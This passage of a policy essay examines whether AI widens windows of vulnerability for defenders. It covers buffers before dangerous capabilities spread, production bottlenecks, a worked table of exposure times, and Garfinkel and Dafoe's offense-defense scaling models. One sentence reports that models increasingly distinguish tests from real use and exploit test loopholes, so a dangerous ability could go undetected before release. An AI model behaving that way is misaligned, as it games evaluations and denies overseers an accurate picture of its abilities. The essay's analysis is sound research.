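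During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests that governments use the time to help power and water companies strengthen their computer security, stockpile protective equipment, and pay for medicines that work against many viruses. Many of these measures do not involve AI.

A buffer gives defenders a head start, so if a counter takes 18 months and the buffer lasts six, the window is 12 months. Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the open release of a dangerous ability, and researchers can get better at predicting when the first model will have it. If a forecast gave defenders another 12 months in this example, they would have 18 months in all and the window would be zero.

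The buffer may be shorter than that. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Forecasts may also fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

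Toner concedes that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Her proposal concerns criminals and terrorists who have to wait for cheap models, so it offers little protection against a rival state that trains leading models of its own.

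### Factories, budgets and crews

Faster design does little to speed up the stages that depend on factories, budgets and people. Ukraine ran short of Patriot missiles even though their maker had finished the design.

Organizations also take time to change. In Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, the gains from electric power hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came after owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines and trained workers differently. Generative AI has spread faster by some measures. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems and say people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer. But a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted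 for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

The two men's essay does not cover military AI, and armies at war accept risks that a hospital would not. Britain took the tank from prototype to battle within a year. In peacetime, however, armed forces may be as slow as any other large organization. A podcast guest interviewed by Rodriguez says AI accounts for roughly 1% of the American defense budget. He thinks the United States and China are competing more over which military culture can adopt the technology successfully than over spending.

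Anyone who expects AI to compress decades of weapons development into a few years has to reject such limits, as the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* does. That reply to Narayanan and Kapoor argues against both slow adoption and strict speed limits on AI progress. For missiles and ships, though, AI would also have to speed up mines, factories and test ranges as much as it speeds up research. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly range from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration if AI begins to speed up AI research.

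### Attackers who can skip steps

Attackers may gain more than defenders from faster design because they often have less to organize. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they accept this point because someone who wants to do harm does not have to reform an organization first. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. Defenders have to detect subtle attacks, keep adapting, and fit their measures into many different systems.

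The argument is strongest for criminals and terrorists, who may need only one success. An army that wants to take territory has to teach its troops new tactics, which can take years. Even small groups face physical obstacles in some fields, such as the materials, special equipment and practical skill needed to make a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus many of the defenses on these obstacles, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

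### Ten times faster and always exposed

The effect of faster design depends on how often new weapons arrive. Suppose a defender needs six months to design a counter and 18 months to produce and field it, and a new weapon arrives every 60 months. AI then makes design ten times faster. In the last column, weapons also arrive every 12 months instead of every 60. The defender is exposed whenever there is at least one weapon it cannot yet counter.

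| | Before AI | Faster design only | Faster design and more frequent weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 months | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
| Production and fielding | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Window for each weapon | 24 months | 18.6 months | 18.6 months |
| Time between new weapons | 60 months | 60 months | 12 months |
| Share of time exposed | 40% | 31% | 100% |
| Average number of unanswered weapons | 0.4 | 0.31 | 1.55 |

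The window for each weapon shrinks by almost a quarter, to 18.6 months, but the defender goes from being exposed 40% of the time to being exposed all the time. Faster design reduces the share of time the defender is exposed only if new weapons come more than 46.5 months apart, because 18.6 months is 40% of that interval. Even instant design would leave a window of 18 months.

A defender who waits to see each weapon before starting work would field its counter 6.6 months after the next weapon had arrived. One who orders earlier may buy the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues call this choice in AI policy in general an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society unprotected.

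Real weapons would not arrive exactly once a year. If they came at random, 12 months apart on average, some gaps would be long enough for the defender to catch up, and it would be exposed 79% of the time. That is still a large increase from the 33% it would have faced before AI. The table also assumes that the defender can work on several counters at once. If it had to finish one before starting the next, after ten years it would have answered only six of the first ten weapons.

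### What would change the result

Automated factories could shorten production and fielding, the longest stage. If a new weapon appeared every year, the defender would have to answer each one in 4.8 months to bring exposure back to 40%. That would leave 4.2 months for production and fielding instead of 18. Makers of simple products, such as Ukraine's interceptor drones, can come close to that speed. But an army still has to train crews, and an attacker with automated factories could also produce weapons faster.

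Software counters don't have to be manufactured. If design took 0.6 months and installation two months, the defender would be exposed for 2.6 months out of every 12, or 22% of the time, less than before AI. A software counter works only if the defender already owns the right equipment, since no update lets a jammer stop a fiber-optic drone. Installation can also take far longer than writing the code, as the record of software patching shows.

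Some defenses work against a whole class of weapons, including ones not yet built, as anti-bomber equipment did against the V-1. In the illustration, such defenses would have to stop about three of every four new weapons when they first appear to bring exposure back to 40%. That would be difficult, since even the box respirator gave only partial protection against mustard gas.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urges governments and companies to put more effort into general preparation, alongside limits on what AI systems can do. Broad defenses need steady funding and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor favor such defenses but admit that the American federal government is not known for being good at either.

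The result also depends on attackers avoiding the bottlenecks that slow defenders. Suppose the 60 months between weapons consisted of 15 months of design and 45 of production, the same proportions as the defender's work. Making design ten times faster would cut the interval only to 46.5 months, and the defender would still be exposed 40% of the time. The same speedup would cut the interval to 12 months only if design took about 53 of the original 60. That is plausible for malicious software, and perhaps for new ways of using drones that factories already make, but much less plausible for submarines or ballistic missiles.

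### More effort on both sides

AI may also change the contest by letting both sides do more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attacker and defender increase their efforts together. In one of their models, a program has *N* flaws and both sides search for them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, neither more than *N*, the attacker can expect to hold

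*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

useful flaws. With ten flaws in the program, the attacker has 1.6 useful ones if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. More effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their model of a ground invasion behaves similarly. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of force, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has two units, the defender can put only 0.2 units at every point, and the attacker gets 1.2 units through by concentrating on two points. If each side has five, the defender can put half a unit at every point, and nothing gets through.

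The pattern appears when a fully covered point is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, an attack that fails at every point fails altogether, and lower levels of effort leave gaps to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defenses can eventually cover every point, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, about 20 missiles get through in an attack of 100, and about 200 in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance of filling the air around a target, since drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they call this far from certain.

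These models cover a single round of conflict and leave out time, so they cannot show how long a window lasts. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they have not explored this in depth. Assuming a growth rate for effort gives a rough length. In the program with ten flaws, the worst stretch begins when each side has found two flaws and ends when each has found eight, which takes two doublings of effort. Faster progress shortens this period in the model, from four years if both sides' effort doubles every two years to one year if it doubles every six months.

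That conclusion depends on the defender fixing flaws as soon as it finds them, which open-source maintainers have not managed with the flaws Anthropic reported. If each side finds eight of the ten flaws but the defender has repaired only one, the attacker has 7.2 useful flaws instead of 1.6.
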